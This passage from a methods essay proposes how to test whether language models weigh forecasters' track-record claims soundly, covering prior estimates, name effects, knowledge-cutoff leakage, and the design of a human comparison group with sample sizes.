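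Critics could also dispute the starting estimate. The answers of 18% and 64% assume that 10% of forecasters are skilled, but nobody knows the real share. If a model reasonably starts at 30%, it should answer 46% for a self-published claim and 87% for an audited one. Researchers can state the share in the prompt or ask for the model's estimate before showing it any claim, preferably in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't influence its later answer. They can then score how far the model moved from its starting estimate instead of scoring its final answer.

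Invented forecasters avoid the problem of existing reputations, but they also leave out the effect of a well-known name, which matters in practice. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across 670,000 trials with 13 models, a source's popularity changed models' beliefs more than its reliability did, although both effects were small. After the main test, researchers could attach the same claim to Kalshi and to an invented exchange and compare the answers. Any difference would measure the effect of the name, though some of that effect could be justified because outsiders have examined Kalshi's record.

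Testing how far models follow a forecaster raises a similar problem when the questions are about real events, because a model may already know what happened. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its knowledge extended to November 2023, and it could then give the date of a US–China summit held that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing the meeting in October. Using invented events, or real ones that haven't happened yet, would rule out prior knowledge of the outcome.

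### A human comparison group

People should take the same prompt test, because a model's mistakes are hard to interpret without knowing how people do. If almost everyone gives a self-published forecaster a 60% chance of being skilled, the description may be misleading, or people may be credulous too. Including a group of statisticians or experienced forecasters would help distinguish these explanations. If these experts came close to 18% and other people did not, the description would probably be clear enough.

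Each person should see only one version, for the same reason that applies to the models. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 270 people per version would be enough to estimate the average to within three points. The three main versions would need roughly 800 people in total.

Models playing human characters would be a cheap but poor substitute for human participants. Another study in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* gave models the survey profiles of real participants and asked them to answer as those people. The models matched the participants' initial confidence in their religious beliefs fairly well. But when a trusted expert called the explanation for a belief "a mystery", the participants' confidence fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale, while the models' barely changed. A test of accuracy claims depends on this kind of reaction to new information.

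The prompts should also tell both people and models whether the forecaster is a human or an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that track record affected an AI's success at persuading people more than it affected a human's. If people assumed the forecaster was a human and the model assumed it was an AI, the two groups would be judging different claims.

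Models' answers shouldn't be graded against the human average. If people on average give the self-published forecaster 50% and a model gives 40%, the model's estimate is better than theirs but still more than twice as high as it should be.
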